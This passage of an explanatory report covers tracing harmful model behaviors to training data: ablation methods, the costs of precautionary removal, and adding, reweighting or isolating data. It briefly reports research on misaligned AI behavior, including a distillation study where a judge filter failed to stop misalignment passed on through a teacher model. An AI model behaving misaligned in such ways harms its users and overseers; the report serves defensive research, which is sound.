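| Clear effect, large loss | 31% | 44% | 13 (9 to 17) | −9 | Replace the answers |

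If random removal had worked nearly as well, there would be no reason to think the column caused the harm. The developer should then ask why less data helps, and might get the same benefit by training for fewer steps. For the small effect, 17 runs on each side would narrow the interval to about 2 points either way and cost another $4,800. If the medical score had dropped by 9 points, the model must also have been learning useful medicine from the column, and having doctors rewrite the column's answers might keep that benefit without the harm.

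In the actual result, the developer gains the full drop in reckless answers, from 45% to 31%. If users ask 10,000 questions like those in the test each month, removal prevents about 1,400 reckless answers a month, or 16,800 a year. Each one prevented costs about $2.40, which is easy to justify when the advice could injure someone. But 31% of the answers would still be reckless, so the developer needs to do more than remove the data.

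### From a search to a small ablation

Most investigations can begin with a word search, which takes much less effort. To find private records, the developer needs little more than a wider search for near-copies. To trace a harmful behavior, the developer should treat the search results only as candidates, and should also rank the data with a safety classifier and a gradient score and check which model wrote each file.

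The first ablation should remove all the leading candidates together, because testing one file at a time can miss redundant sources. If the rate of the behavior falls no further than it does after random removal, the developer can look elsewhere. If it falls further, the developer can restore half of the candidates and retrain, then do the same with only the other half. If the behavior returns both times, each half contains enough to cause it. If it returns only once, the developer can keep dividing the half that brought it back. This usually takes far fewer runs than testing every combination.

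Results from running these tests on a small model may not carry over to a large one. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) warns that filters designed to improve data quality may help at small scale but do worse than no filtering as computation grows. Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend for filters that remove a subject, though they measured whether the model stays ignorant of that subject, not whether it becomes more capable. Before paying for the full run, a developer can test two or three model sizes to see whether the removal effect grows or shrinks with scale.

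### Acting before there is proof

Waiting for an ablation can seem irresponsible when the possible harm is severe and the suspected file is easy to replace. Suppose a file has a probability p of being a source, each source would do harm worth H, and removing the file costs C. Removal then makes sense when

$$pH>C$$

If H is $1 million and C is $500, removing a file breaks even at a probability of 0.05%. With these figures, a developer who insisted on 95% confidence would leave many dangerous files in place.

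But the same reasoning supports deleting almost everything. In the earlier example with 1,000 documents on one subject, a word match raised the chance that a document was a true source from 1% to only 1.12%, and a failed match lowered it to 0.5%. The expected harm is $11,200 for each matching document and $5,000 for each non-matching one. Both are far above $500, so the developer should apparently delete all 1,000 documents regardless of the word search results.

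A developer also can't judge the harm of removing many files from the harm of removing one. Removing one article on insulin does no damage, but a model trained without any cannot help diabetics. Some removals will make the behavior worse, such as removing the refusals of harmful requests that attribution methods mistook for unsafe examples. If removal has a probability q of causing harm K, the condition becomes $pH>C+qK$, and without an ablation the developer has little idea of either probability. The developer may also stop investigating after an untested removal while the real source is still in the data.

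Removing a file before an ablation has tested whether it caused the behavior is still reasonable when the file is small and replaceable and the harm would be serious. The developer can leave the file out of the next training run, keep a copy and run the ablation afterward. Until the results are in, the developer should tell anyone who supplied the file that it was removed as a precaution and is not known to be the cause.

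### Removing, adding or reweighting

Removing data is often not the best way to change a behavior, even when the source is known. In pretraining experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced harmful choices far more than filtering out text about AI did. After post-training, models trained on the added documents behaved about equally well with or without the filter. The researchers concluded that filtering added too little benefit to justify its complexity and the risk of losing useful data.

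Adding text worked badly against dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues mixed documents containing false biology into the later stage of training, hoping to make the models even less capable. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. They suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better. Adding text also leaves private records in the data.

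A filter can miss a harmful influence that comes from outside the text it examines. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model guides how it should change them. Before each update, a judge discarded the student's misaligned answers, which were 15% to 20% of the total. The final misalignment rate of a Llama student was 39.6% with this filter and 39.3% without it, and the differences were equally small for Qwen and Olmo students. The harm came through the teacher's guidance, so the remedy would be to use a different teacher.

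Reweighting keeps the data but changes how much the model learns from it. A developer can halve the weight of a suspected source, which keeps more of its useful content but may also leave more of the harm. IF-Guide went further and penalized toxic tokens by giving them a negative weight.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method for controlling where in a network learning happens. Researchers at AE Studio, working with Anthropic, added a removable group of neurons for each of four subjects, including virology and cybersecurity. When the model trained on virology text, only the virology neurons could change. Deleting those neurons afterward removed the knowledge roughly as well as filtering the text out of the training data would have, and keeping them preserved it for trusted users. One training run produced 16 versions of the model, while filtering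 would have required a separate run for each. The researchers have tested the method only on models with up to 5 billion parameters, and mainly by how well the models predict text. A developer must also label the text before training, so the method cannot help with a behavior whose source is still unknown.
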